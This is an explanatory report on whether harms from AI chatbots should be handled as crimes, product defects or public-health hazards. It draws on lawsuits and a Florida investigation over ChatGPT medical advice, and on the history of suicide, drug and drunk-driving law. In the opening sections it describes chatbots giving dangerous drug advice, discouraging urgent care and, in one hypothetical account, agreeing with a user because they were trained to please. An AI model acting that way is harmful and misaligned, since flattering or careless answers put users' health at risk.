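# AI Failures as Crimes, Product Defects or Health Hazards: How the Classification Shapes Governance

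## What changes when a failure is called a crime, a defect or a health hazard?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes contribute to injuries and deaths, and governments then have to decide what kind of problem this is. Other fields offer three answers. Prosecutors can treat the event as a crime and punish whoever is guilty, courts can treat it as a product defect and make the company pay, or a health agency can treat it as a hazard to count and reduce across a population. Each answer is a classification (or frame), which determines who deals with the harm and by what rules. A lasting change from one classification to another is a reclassification. For example, many countries moved suicide from the criminal law to the health services, and drunk driving became a serious crime in the United States.

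An imaginary case illustrates the differences. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts his back and asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of internal bleeding, but the chatbot tells him that a week of ibuprofen is fine. On the fifth day he collapses with a bleeding stomach. He survives but misses a month of work and gets a large hospital bill.

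Real lawsuits come close to this. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* describes a suit that Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed in July 2026 against OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner when he had dizzy spells, and that they would not be urgent until he had had eight to ten of them. A blood clot in his lung then nearly killed him. In October, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported a similar suit by a man in Washington state, who says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was hospitalized.

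### The prosecutor's office

A prosecutor brings a criminal case in the name of the state. The man with the bleeding stomach can complain to the police and testify, but he cannot make anyone file charges. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must prove both a forbidden act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind. Many American states define that state of mind using terms from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the code ranks four mental states by blameworthiness and is meant to replace older words, such as "wickedly", that have no fixed meaning. A person acts purposely when the harm is the goal, knowingly when practically certain that it will follow, and recklessly when disregarding a known risk. Negligence, the least blameworthy, means the person should have been aware of the risk but was not.

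Nobody at the chatbot's developer wanted this man to bleed or knew that he existed, so a prosecutor would more likely argue recklessness than intent. If internal tests had shown that the model missed one in twenty dangerous drug combinations, and an executive had read the results and released it anyway, the prosecutor would have at least the beginning of a case. If nobody had run the tests, the prosecutor would be left with negligence, which is often not enough for a serious charge.

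The chatbot cannot stand trial, so the prosecutor needs a guilty person or company. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Because it is not, the office is relying on a Florida law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as responsible as the person who commits it. That theory would not help in the warfarin case, because taking ibuprofen is legal and so the company aided no crime. The prosecutor would have to find an offence that the company itself committed.

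The Florida investigation also shows the kind of records such a case produces. The office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of everyone who works on ChatGPT. These records can reveal a lot about one company, including what its people knew, but they do not show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers.

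### The civil court

Here the injured man starts the case himself, if he can find a lawyer who will take it. His two main options are negligence and strict liability. In a negligence claim, he argues that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing the model on common drug combinations or not making it send such questions to a pharmacist. Civil negligence is easier to prove than criminal negligence, which usually requires a gross departure from ordinary care. Under strict product liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, but the man must still prove that the product had a defect. In his case that would be a design defect, which is a flaw in the design of the whole product line rather than a fault in one unit. American states differ on how to test for design defects.

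Plaintiffs seldom sue on a single legal theory. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* counts eight causes of action in the Winters suit, and Hansen lists defective design, negligent undertaking, unfair competition and invasion of privacy among them. The defendants include OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The burden of proof is lighter in a civil suit than in a criminal court. Studies de Jure's *The Burden of Proof* divides it into a duty to present evidence and a duty to persuade the judge or jury to a certain standard. In criminal cases the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which the US Supreme Court declared a constitutional requirement in 1970. In most civil cases the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. The difference matters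 a good deal for chatbots because causation is so easy to dispute. The man might have taken the ibuprofen anyway, or he might have bled on warfarin alone. If a jury thinks it 70 percent likely that the advice caused the injury, he has proved causation for a civil claim, but a prosecutor with the same evidence has failed. Winters has some help in proving causation because, according to the complaint, one of his own doctors blamed the clot on the weeks of immobility in the recliner.

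A plaintiff who wins usually gets money. Courts can also order a defendant to do something or stop doing it, and such an order can reach much further than compensation. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reported that Uthmeier had asked, in a civil case, for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new models until it adds safety measures. A lawsuit leaves a public record of the complaint and any evidence that comes out at trial, but many suits end in settlements whose terms stay private.

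### The health agency

A health agency can act without a suspect or a plaintiff. It would open a file when hospitals, poison centres or the developer reported enough bleeds to suggest a pattern, and the man with the bad back would be one case in it. The agency would want to know how many people asked a chatbot about mixing medicines and what share of them came to harm. The evidence it needs depends on the action it takes. It can publish a warning on fairly thin evidence, but would need much more evidence, and a statute authorising it, to restrict a product.

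The agency can also act without being sure about any individual. Suppose 100 patients bleed after similar advice, and for each of them the chance that the advice was the cause is 60 percent. A prosecutor could not convict anyone for any of these injuries, though all 100 patients might prove causation in a civil court. The agency would estimate that the advice caused about 60 of the bleeds, and that is enough to justify looking for a remedy, even without knowing which 60. It can also seek the remedy from people who were not at fault. If the cheapest fix is a sticker on the warfarin bottle, it can ask pharmacists to add one.

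The weakness of relying on rates is that they reveal little about a particular person. The Winters complaint cites research in which ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of acute cases. That rate would alarm a health agency, but it does little to show what happened to Winters. He fell ill using an older model, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

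Treating harms as risks to manage has other drawbacks. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 article on AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union, calls it "a choice with consequences". On her account, regulators who take this approach typically assume that people will go on using the technology and try to repair it, without considering whether a company should deploy it at all. The approach works best on harms that officials can quantify, and it typically does not compensate the injured. The man with the hospital bill could still have to pay it even if chatbots became safer for everyone else.

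| | Crime | Product defect | Health hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | A prosecutor, for the state | The injured person, or sometimes a state attorney general | The agency, when reports suggest a pattern |
| What they have to show | A forbidden act and, for most serious crimes, mens rea | Harm, its cause, and either a lack of reasonable care (negligence) or a defect (strict liability) | A recurring harm that some measure could reduce |
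| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not | No single standard; stronger measures need stronger evidence |
| Who has to answer | A person or company with a guilty state of mind | The developer, the deployer (the company or public body that put the system to use), sometimes executives | Anyone able to lower the risk, at fault or not |
| What follows | Fines, prison for individuals, court supervision | Compensation, sometimes an order to change or stop | Warnings, redesign, restrictions; typically no compensation |
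| What data remain | Internal documents about one event, and a verdict if there is a trial | A public complaint, trial evidence, often a private settlement | Counts and rates for a population |

### Who decides what kind of problem it is

People decide which column the warfarin case belongs in, because the facts don't settle it, and they have reasons for preferring one column to another. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield offers useful terms for this in *The Culture of Public Problems*, a 1981 study of drinking and driving. Ownership of a problem is the power to define it publicly and to say what should be done about it. Causal responsibility is a belief about what brought the problem about. Political responsibility is the obligation to do something about the problem, and it can fall on someone who did not cause it, as when a city has to deal with a flood. Someone can think that the man with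 the bad back was foolish to trust a chatbot and still hold that the developer must fix the problem.

Gusfield studied the figure of the "killer drunk", which drew attention to the bad motorist and away from roads and institutions. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of his book, stresses his conclusion that this picture came from political and ethical choices and not from objective conditions. Even without accepting all of this strong claim, one can see competition for ownership in the AI cases. In May 2026, for example, a family sued OpenAI over their son's fatal overdose. "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today," his mother said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Her lawyers use the language of products instead. Dataconomy (2026) quotes one of them,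 Meetali Jain, on a "defective AI product" that OpenAI knew people were using for medical triage. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version in question is no longer available. This reply implies that the son used the product for something it was not meant for and that the problem is partly in the past.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone describes more specifically how such contests work. She sorts explanations of harm by whether someone purposefully guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. The warfarin case fits all four of the resulting categories.

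Told as an accident, the story is that the model picks its words partly by chance, this answer came out wrong, and nobody could have foreseen it. The man was unlucky. Told as an intentional harm, it is that the developer knew about such errors and released the model because a delay would have cost money. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, puts cigarette makers who went on selling after they had evidence of harm in this cell. (Stone's "intentional" is therefore looser than the Model Penal Code's "purposely". Cigarette makers did not aim at cancer.)

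In the inadvertent story, harm is an unwanted side effect of a deliberate act. The developer trained the chatbot to be agreeable because users like that, and it agreed with a man who was hoping to hear yes. In the mechanical story, the harm comes through an intermediary with no will of its own, "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". In this version, the developer built a machine to answer every question confidently, and it did. AI models don't fit neatly into either story. Developers train them toward general aims but don't choose individual answers, so it is debatable whether a bad answer is the design working as intended or a side effect of it.

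Accusers describe a harm as intentional, because intent carries the most blame, while the accused describe it as an accident or good intentions gone wrong. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company "knowingly" released a dangerous product and suppressed internal warnings. Officials accused of a blunder shift blame away from themselves. According to the textbook, human error caused Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. A health agency can partly avoid this dispute because it can reduce a harm before anyone has settled which account is true.

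### Several classes at once

More than one column of the table can apply at once. Uthmeier's office began its criminal investigation in April 2026 and filed its civil suit in June, while the investigation was still open. In September, Uthmeier proposed a new law with criminal penalties for companies and said he would call on the state's medical board to investigate chatbots for practising medicine unlawfully (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The injunction request came three weeks later. The remedies also overlap. The proposed criminal penalties include payments to victims, which a civil court would normally order, and a court-ordered monitor, which looks more like regulation.

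There is some experimental evidence that labels affect which responses people favor. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* cites a 2011 study whose participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned toward law-and-order responses, while those who read about a virus put more weight on public-health-style measures. A majority of the virus group still favored law and order, but it was a smaller majority. The study measured what people recommend after reading a description, so it is only indirect evidence of how labels affect what governments do.

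Events and public attitudes also influence how a failure is classified. Florida opened a criminal investigation because an elected official responded to two deaths and a chat log, not because someone had reclassified chatbots. If OpenAI now changes how ChatGPT handles talk of violence, the cause might be the threat of prosecution, the civil suits, or the publicity that produced both. It is just as hard to isolate the effect of classification on suicide, addiction or drunk driving. A society that stops prosecuting people for attempting suicide has probably already begun to think differently about suicide, and may also be spending more on treatment. A fall in deaths after the law changes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it. The evidence is stronger if places that changed their law at different times saw deaths fall at matching times, or if deaths stayed level where attitudes shifted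 but the law did not.

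## What happened when suicide and addiction moved from crime to health?

Suicide and addiction are well-known cases of a problem moving from criminal law to the health services. Studies of the results conflict, partly because a change in the law can also change the records that researchers use to measure its effects.

In Tudor and Stuart England, the Crown took the goods of a person who died by suicide if a coroner's jury found that they had been sane. If the jury found insanity, the family kept the goods. Walsh (2008), in *Suicide, attempted suicide and prevention in Ireland and elsewhere*, cites a count of 9,467 cases between 1485 and 1659, only 156 of which ended in a finding of insanity. Indecon's *Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof on Recorded Rate of Suicide* (2024) recounts that by 1894 a doctor named Strahan was complaining that 98 percent of verdicts on the dead were temporary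 insanity, compared with 4 percent for people who survived an attempt. Juries had probably become unwilling to disgrace families and used the verdict to avoid doing so, since insanity had surely not become sixty times more common.

### Where suicide is still a crime

France stopped treating attempted suicide as a crime in 1810, and Sweden did so in 1864. England and Wales followed in 1961, when the Ministry of Health advised that people who attempt suicide should get psychiatric help. Canada repealed its law in 1972 and Ireland in 1993. India's Mental Healthcare Act of 2017, in force from 2018, requires officials to presume that anyone who attempts suicide is under severe stress and needs care. However, the offence stayed in the penal code until 2024.

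United for Global Mental Health's *Suicide Report 2024* (2024) counts 25 countries where suicide remains a criminal offence, with typical prison terms of one to three years. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) campaigns against these laws, and a 2026 update of its *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019) describes some countries removing penalties and others introducing or restoring them. Ghana and Malaysia repealed their laws in 2023. Kenya's High Court ruled the offence unconstitutional in January 2025, but parliament has not yet repealed it. Nigeria's cabinet approved a repeal in August 2026, but the legislature has not passed it. Pakistan decriminalised attempts in 2022, but its Federal Shariat Court reinstated the penalties in May 2026, ruling that the repeal was contrary to Islam. An appeal is pending. In 2022, Jordan made it a crime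 for the first time to attempt suicide in a public place.

Repealing laws against attempted suicide usually protects only the person in crisis. The International Association for Suicide Prevention cites a review of 192 countries, 142 of which punished people who assisted or encouraged a suicide. Singapore stopped prosecuting attempts in 2020, but abetting a suicide there still carries a prison sentence of up to ten years. Suicide has therefore moved only partly from crime to health. The change doesn't protect third parties accused of encouraging a suicide, as some families now accuse chatbot companies of doing in civil suits.

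### Did repeal change the suicide rate?

Supporters of criminal penalties say they deter people from attempting suicide or using drugs. Opponents say fear of arrest keeps people from calling an ambulance or telling a doctor the truth. *Centering decriminalization of suicide in low* (Ochuku, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports, for instance, that a person in Kenya with a record for attempting suicide could be refused the Certificate of Good Conduct required in many parts of working life. Both effects are plausible, so the question is which is larger.

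The psychologist David Lester compared suicide rates in the five years before and after repeal in Canada, England and Wales, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand and Sweden. The average rose 16 percent, from 9.66 to 11.24 per 100,000 people a year, a statistically significant increase. The figures appear in *Decriminalizing suicide attempt in the 21st century* (Lew, Lester and colleagues, 2022). IASP leaves this study out of its review of the evidence but cites Lester's separate papers on Canada and New Zealand, which found no increase.

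Part of that rise may have begun before the laws changed. In Ireland, one of the seven, the recorded rate had been climbing since the late 1960s. *Suicide shall cease to be a crime* (Osman, Parnell and Haley, 2017) covers a much longer period in Ireland, using all 10,353 suicides that the state recorded between 1970 and 2000. It found no significant change in suicides after the 1993 repeal, but a large and significant drop in deaths of "undetermined" cause.

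Sri Lanka repealed its suicide law in 1998, but Ochuku and colleagues report that restrictions on a common lethal means prevented at least 93,000 deaths there between 1995 and 2015. Anyone who simply compared suicide deaths before and after the repeal would therefore credit it with lives that the restrictions saved.

Figures for short periods can also mislead. IASP repeats a report that suicides in Singapore fell by 45 percent in the nine months after the law changed in January 2020. But the charity Samaritans of Singapore counted 452 suicides in all of 2020, up from 400 in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with such a fall.

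*Criminalisation of suicide and suicide rates* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compared suicide rates in 171 countries in 2012, 23 of which had laws against attempted suicide, and adjusted for religion, unemployment and level of development. Rates were about a third higher in the countries with these laws, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4 percent lower to 84 percent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Among women, rates were about 49 percent higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Among the most developed countries, rates were lower where the law punished attempts, but only four countries in that group had such laws (Brunei, Cyprus, Qatar and Singapore), and they differ from the rest of the group in many other ways.

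Lew and colleagues matched 20 countries that penalise suicide attempts with 20 that do not, choosing each partner from the same region and with the same majority religion. In this comparison, the countries with the laws had *lower* suicide rates. Averaging the rates in their tables gives a fall from 10.7 to 8.6 per 100,000 between 2000 and 2019 in the penalising countries, and from 17.2 to 11.6 in the others. Supporters of the laws could cite the lower rates, and opponents could cite the slower decline. Lew and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inadequate to call criminalisation beneficial or harmful.

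The two international studies point in opposite directions partly because their data differ, even though both took their rates from the World Health Organization (WHO). For the 18 penalising countries that appear in both papers, the average 2012 rate is 13.3 per 100,000 in Wu and colleagues' table and 9.5 in Lew and colleagues' table. Sudan's rate is 17.2 in the first and 5.1 in the second. Tanzania's also falls, from 24.9 to 8.5, while Ghana's rises from 3.1 to 13.0. Presumably the WHO revised its estimates between the two downloads. It may have revised those for the other countries as well, so these differences do not show that the result for women would disappear with newer data, but someone should test whether it does.

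They also disagree about which countries have the law. Wu and colleagues count Sri Lanka as penalising attempts in 2012, and its rate of 28.8 is the second highest on their list. Lew and colleagues date its repeal to 1998. With only 23 countries in the group, misclassifying one with such a high rate could affect the result.

*Decriminalizing suicide* (Ganguli, Singh and Das, 2025) examined how suicide rates changed within each of 35 Indian states and territories from 2001 to 2020, a period in which national law decriminalised suicide attempts. After adjustment, the national rate following decriminalisation was 1.04 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 2.11. That interval runs from roughly a halving to a doubling of the rate, so IASP overstates the result when it cites it as evidence that suicide mortality did not increase.

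In the less developed states, the rate rose to 1.86 times its earlier level (interval 1.03 to 3.36). More people may have died, in places with few psychiatrists and little support, or officials and families may have become more willing to report suicides. Ganguli and colleagues mention estimates that official databases had missed as many as half of India's suicides. To test the second explanation, they checked whether deaths recorded as accidents or homicides fell as suicides rose, but the paper gives contradictory results. The results section reports a fall, which would fit relabelling, while the discussion of limitations reports an increase, which would not.

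The Indian study also has no comparison group, because every state came under the new law at the same time. It has only two and a half years of data after the change, including the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Ireland's undetermined deaths

Ireland has unusually good documentation of how deaths are recorded, and it shows why the Indian question is so hard to settle. Before 1993, suicide was a crime in Ireland and coroners could not declare anyone guilty of a crime, so a verdict of suicide was arguably unlawful. Some relatives went to court on that ground. The Irish Times' *Confusion over legislation means real suicide rate is still unknown* reports that many suicides were recorded as "undetermined" or "death by misadventure" instead. Walsh summarises studies in Dublin between the 1950s and 1970s that put the true rate at about three times the official one.

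If the criminal law alone had kept coroners from recording deaths as suicides, repeal would have led to fewer undetermined deaths and a jump in recorded suicides. That jump could have been misread as evidence that decriminalisation causes suicides. A change in recording like this could well explain part of the increase that Lester found across seven nations, but Ireland did not follow this pattern.

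By 1968, 25 years before Ireland decriminalised suicide, the Irish statistics office had a way to identify suicides without relying on coroners. *Inquested deaths in Ireland* (National Suicide Research Foundation, 2007) reports that after each inquest, the office sent a police officer a confidential form asking whether the death appeared to be an accident, a suicide, a homicide or of undetermined cause. Statisticians relied heavily on the answer. *A Study of the Irish System of Recording Suicide Deaths* (Corcoran and Arensman, 2010) examined the forms for 2002 and found that the office had recorded 485 of the 495 deaths that police thought were suicides as suicides.

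In 1968, Ireland adopted the international category of "undetermined" deaths. Walsh notes that accidental deaths then dropped sharply, which suggests that many earlier "accidents" had been suicides. Recorded suicides rose from 71 in 1968 to 172 in 1976, although suicide remained a crime throughout that period. Some of the increase may reflect a real rise in suicides.

The number of undetermined deaths does not track the criminal law closely either. It fell from 120 in 1979 to five in 1995, but Kelleher, Corcoran and colleagues (1996), in *Improving procedures for recording suicide statistics*, found that the Irish rate had already fallen significantly between 1976 and 1992, before the 1993 repeal. The Irish Times attributes the fall to better information from the police. The number then rose to 46 in 1999 and, by Walsh's figures, 87 in 2003, although suicide remained legal. The drop that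 Osman and colleagues detected after 1993 is therefore weak evidence that repeal made reporting more honest.

Coroners went on applying the criminal standard of proof after suicide stopped being a crime. Mental Health Reform's *Suicide Reporting Briefing Note* (2025) reports that, as late as October 2025, an Irish coroner needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that the dead person had intended to die. England and Wales kept the same standard for more than half a century after decriminalising suicide. A court lowered it to the civil standard in 2018, and the Supreme Court confirmed the change in 2020, reasoning that the old standard belonged to a time when suicide was a crime.

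Indecon, an Irish economics consultancy, compared England and Wales with Ireland, where the standard of proof had not changed, and concluded that the lower standard had raised recorded suicides by 20 to 25 percent. By that estimate, the same change in Ireland would add 100 to 125 recorded suicides a year. Indecon did the work free of charge for a charity that wants Ireland to make the change. The estimate for Ireland may also be too high, because it assumes that Irish statistics depend on verdicts as English ones do. Corcoran and Arensman suggest that Irish police may already use the civil standard, and the official figure depends largely on the police form.

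A government can repeal a crime in a day, but the crime's rules of evidence can stay in force for decades. Anyone comparing rates before and after the repeal has to know who records the cases, what standard of evidence they use, and when either changed, because better reporting can look like an increase in harm.

### How Portugal's system works

Addiction moved from crime to health less completely than suicide did. Drug dealing is a serious crime almost everywhere, and reformers have generally changed the law only for people who carry small amounts for their own use. Portugal's reform, in force since July 2001, is the most famous. Possession for personal use remains unlawful there, but it is now an administrative offence, roughly like a traffic violation, instead of a crime.

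A police officer who finds someone with drugs confiscates them and checks the quantity. The guideline is ten days' supply for one person, which is one gram of heroin or 25 grams of herbal cannabis. Below that amount, the officer normally refers the person to a local "dissuasion commission" instead of starting a prosecution, and the person must appear before it within 72 hours. Above it, prosecutors may look for evidence of dealing, although since 2023 the quantity alone has not determined whether the person is treated as a dealer.

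The commission has three members, one trained in law and the others in fields such as medicine, psychology and social work. They talk with the person to judge whether he or she is dependent on drugs. The commission suspends proceedings for someone who is not dependent and has no earlier case, and usually nothing further happens. It also suspends them for a dependent person who agrees to treatment. It cannot force anyone into treatment or fine a dependent person, but it can require regular visits to a health service or ban someone from certain places. It can fine people who are not dependent and keep coming back.

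Portugal introduced the panels while it was greatly expanding services for drug users. *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (Hughes and Stevens, 2010) reports that the number of drug users in treatment rose from 23,654 in 1998 to 38,532 in 2008. The strategy behind this growth dates from 1999, before Portugal changed the criminal law. HIV infections among drug users fell over the following decade, as one would expect from more treatment and more clean needles even if possession had remained a crime.

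Drug deaths in Portugal raise the same kind of problem as suicides in Ireland. In *A Resounding Success or a Disastrous Failure* (2012), Hughes and Stevens examined why admirers and critics of the policy could quote official figures that moved in opposite directions. Critics used the number of bodies that tested positive for drugs, which rises when laboratories test more bodies, as Portuguese laboratories did. Admirers used the number of deaths that doctors attributed to drugs, which fell. The second figure is the better measure of overdoses, but it can't be used to separate the effect of the panels from that of the clinics.

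### Oregon, British Columbia and fentanyl

Oregon voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020 with 58 percent of the vote. From February 2021, a person caught with a small amount of heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine got a $100 ticket. Calling a hotline for a health screening canceled the fine, but ignoring the ticket had no real consequence, and no one had to appear before a panel. The measure also set aside cannabis tax revenue for treatment and other services.

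The penalties ended on schedule, but the services were late. Most of the first $300 million or so reached providers only in the second half of 2022. The hotline took 119 calls in its first 15 months and cost more than $7,000 a call, according to a 2023 audit by Oregon's Secretary of State. The Oregon Health Authority counted 280 deaths from unintentional opioid overdoses in 2019 and 956 in 2022, and public drug use became a major political complaint. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again. Since September of that year it has been a misdemeanour punishable by up to 180 days in jail, though counties may offer people treatment before they face a charge.

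Two 2023 studies reached different conclusions about whether Measure 110 increased overdose deaths. In *Does Drug Decriminalization Increase Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths?*, the economist Noah Spencer estimated that the measure caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. In *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose in Oregon and Washington*, Joshi, Rivera and colleagues found no significant association over a similar period. Both studies compared Oregon with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states chosen to match Oregon's overdose deaths before the change. The method works only if nothing else affected overdose deaths in Oregon, but not in the comparison states, at the same time.

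Fentanyl, an opioid many times stronger than heroin, was also reaching the West at about this time, years after it had taken over the illegal drug supply in the eastern United States. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) used the share of fentanyl in drugs that police laboratories tested to date its arrival in each state. Its rapid spread in Oregon began in the first half of 2021, almost exactly when Measure 110 took effect. They also found that the measure was associated with more deaths, but the association disappeared when they adjusted for fentanyl.

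This is the most convincing of the three results because it explains how someone could find an effect that isn't there. But if decriminalisation itself helped fentanyl spread in Oregon, adjusting for fentanyl would remove part of the harm the study was meant to measure. That is less likely because fentanyl also spread through western states that had kept their criminal penalties.

British Columbia's pilot began in January 2023, under a three-year exemption from Canada's federal drug law. Adults could carry a combined total of up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. Police did not ticket or fine them, and gave them information about services if they wanted it. In May 2024, after complaints about drug use in hospitals, parks and other public places, the federal government restored criminal penalties in most public spaces at the province's request. In January 2026 the province said it would not ask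 to renew the exemption because the pilot had not delivered the results it hoped for. The exemption expired at the end of that month.

It is less clear whether the pilot did harm than whether it was popular. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) compared British Columbia with other provinces. Hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 33 percent after the province began prescribing opioids as an alternative to street drugs, and were 58 percent above the original level after it added decriminalisation. The study found no clear change in deaths. The extra admissions might reflect more overdoses, but they might also include people who would once have been too afraid of the police to call an ambulance, in which case some of the increase would be a good result.

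### Does calling addiction a disease reduce stigma?

Advocates of the health classification often hope that it will change attitudes as well as the law. They argue that people who come to see addiction as a brain disease will stop treating it as a moral failing. Psychologists have tested this idea on mental disorders in general by giving some participants a biological or genetic explanation of a person's condition and comparing their attitudes with those of other participants.

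Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The 'Side Effects' of Medicalization*, combined 28 such experiments. Biological explanations lowered blame modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also made people more pessimistic about recovery, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps because believing that someone could not help becoming ill makes it easier to believe that they cannot help staying ill. Participants also rated the person as somewhat more dangerous, although that result may reflect journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Their willingness to live near or work with the person typically did not change.

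The same trade-off appears in attitudes to addiction. Kelly, Greene and Abry (2021), in *A US National Randomized Study to Guide How Best to Reduce Stigma*, gave 3,635 American adults a description of a person being treated for opioid addiction. The descriptions differed only in the label for the addiction, which ranged from "chronically relapsing brain disease" to "problem". The brain-disease label produced the least blame, but "problem" produced more optimism about recovery and less fear of the person. Like the study of crime as a beast or a virus, these experiments record only immediate reactions, but they give reason to doubt that reclassifying a condition as medical improves every attitude toward it.

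### Repeal without services

Governments often remove a punishment without building a treatment system, which needs money and trained staff for years after the vote to repeal. Ochuku and colleagues, who support decriminalising suicide, worry that poorer countries will make "token" changes to the law that leave people at risk no better off. Evidence from India gives this worry some support. A national survey across 12 states in 2015 and 2016 found that about 85 percent of people with mental disorders were not receiving treatment, and Ganguli and colleagues cite reports that police continued to harass people who had survived a suicide attempt after the law prohibited it.

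Some countries deliberately combined repeal with health measures. Guyana's 2022 law, as IASP describes it, decriminalized attempted suicide and set up a national suicide prevention commission. Malaysia gave crisis officers the power to take people into care instead of custody. In Ireland the link was looser, but the National Suicide Research Foundation credits the 1993 repeal with starting the country's prevention work. A national task force followed in 1995, then a longer police form with questions about the dead person's health and circumstances. Repeal may have helped there mainly by making it acceptable for the state to study suicide.

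Services can also shrink while the law stays the same. In *Once Hailed for Decriminalizing Drugs, Portugal Is Now Having Doubts* (2023), The Washington Post reported that Portugal's funding for drug oversight dropped from 76 million euros to 16 million after a reorganisation in 2012. By 2023, police and residents in Porto were complaining of open drug use, and some blamed decriminalisation, which had been in force for 22 years.

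In 2021 and much of 2022, Oregon had decriminalised drug possession but had few of the promised services. When legislators restored the penalties in 2024, they kept the grants for treatment.

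## What happened when drunk driving became a serious crime?

Unlike suicide and addiction, drunk driving came to be treated more seriously as a crime. It had been illegal for almost as long as cars had been common, but juries often sympathised with the driver. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, legislators redefined the offence by the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, and campaigners persuaded much of the public to see it as a form of killing. Many countries changed their laws in different years and kept detailed counts of road deaths, so the effects are easier to study than those of repealing a suicide law.

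### From "under the influence" to a fixed limit

The first drunk-driving laws prohibited driving while "intoxicated" or "under the influence" of drink. In *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, a survey of research from around the world, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1981) explains that legislators meant to target grossly drunk drivers, and that prosecutors had trouble convicting even those drivers unless they had crashed.

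Practical methods of measuring blood alcohol became available in the 1920s. Researchers then found that drink impairs skill and judgment well before a person looks drunk, and that the risk of a crash rises increasingly steeply above a concentration of about 0.05 percent. Ross noted that some of the link between alcohol and crashes may have other causes, because young men both drink more and crash more, but he thought alcohol itself very likely explained a large part of it.

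In 1936 Norway made it an offence to drive above a set blood-alcohol concentration, whether or not the driver seemed drunk. Sweden followed in 1941. Ross found no drop in road deaths when either law took effect, though the records were crude and few people had cars. Norway's two leading motoring magazines did not mention the new law in 1936 or 1937.

Britain's experience shows why a fixed alcohol limit mattered. From 1962, British courts could hear evidence from blood tests, but the offence was still driving while one's ability was "impaired", and no law specified how much alcohol counted as impairment. Courts usually used a very cautious table to convert the test result into an estimated number of drinks, and drivers with extremely high readings stood a good chance of acquittal. The British Medical Association, which regarded drink-driving as a health problem, lost patience and campaigned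 for a fixed limit, so doctors helped to make the criminal law stricter.

The Road Safety Act of 1967 set the limit at 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, or 0.08 percent. Anyone who drove above the limit was guilty, however well they were driving, and the law punished refusing a test in the same way as failing one. The government had wanted random testing but dropped the idea after protests about civil liberties. Police could demand a breath test only after an accident or a moving traffic offence, or if they had reason to suspect the driver had been drinking.

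American states took a similar path after the breathalyser, invented in the 1950s, gave police a cheap and fairly accurate test. In *Punishment and Deterrence* (2014), the economist Benjamin Hansen writes that states began with generous blood-alcohol limits of about 0.15 percent. Many had moved to 0.10 by the 1980s, and 0.08 became nearly universal around 2000.

Under a fixed alcohol limit, prosecutors no longer had to persuade a jury that the driver was impaired, only that the reading was too high. After New Zealand adopted a limit in 1969, the share of prosecutions ending in conviction reached 96 to 97 percent. Defence lawyers began to challenge the procedure instead. For a time, British judges held that a man who reached his house while police were chasing him was no longer a driver and so could not be asked for a breath test. Other drivers took a large drink after an accident, saying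 it was to calm their nerves, so that nobody could tell how much they had drunk beforehand.

### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

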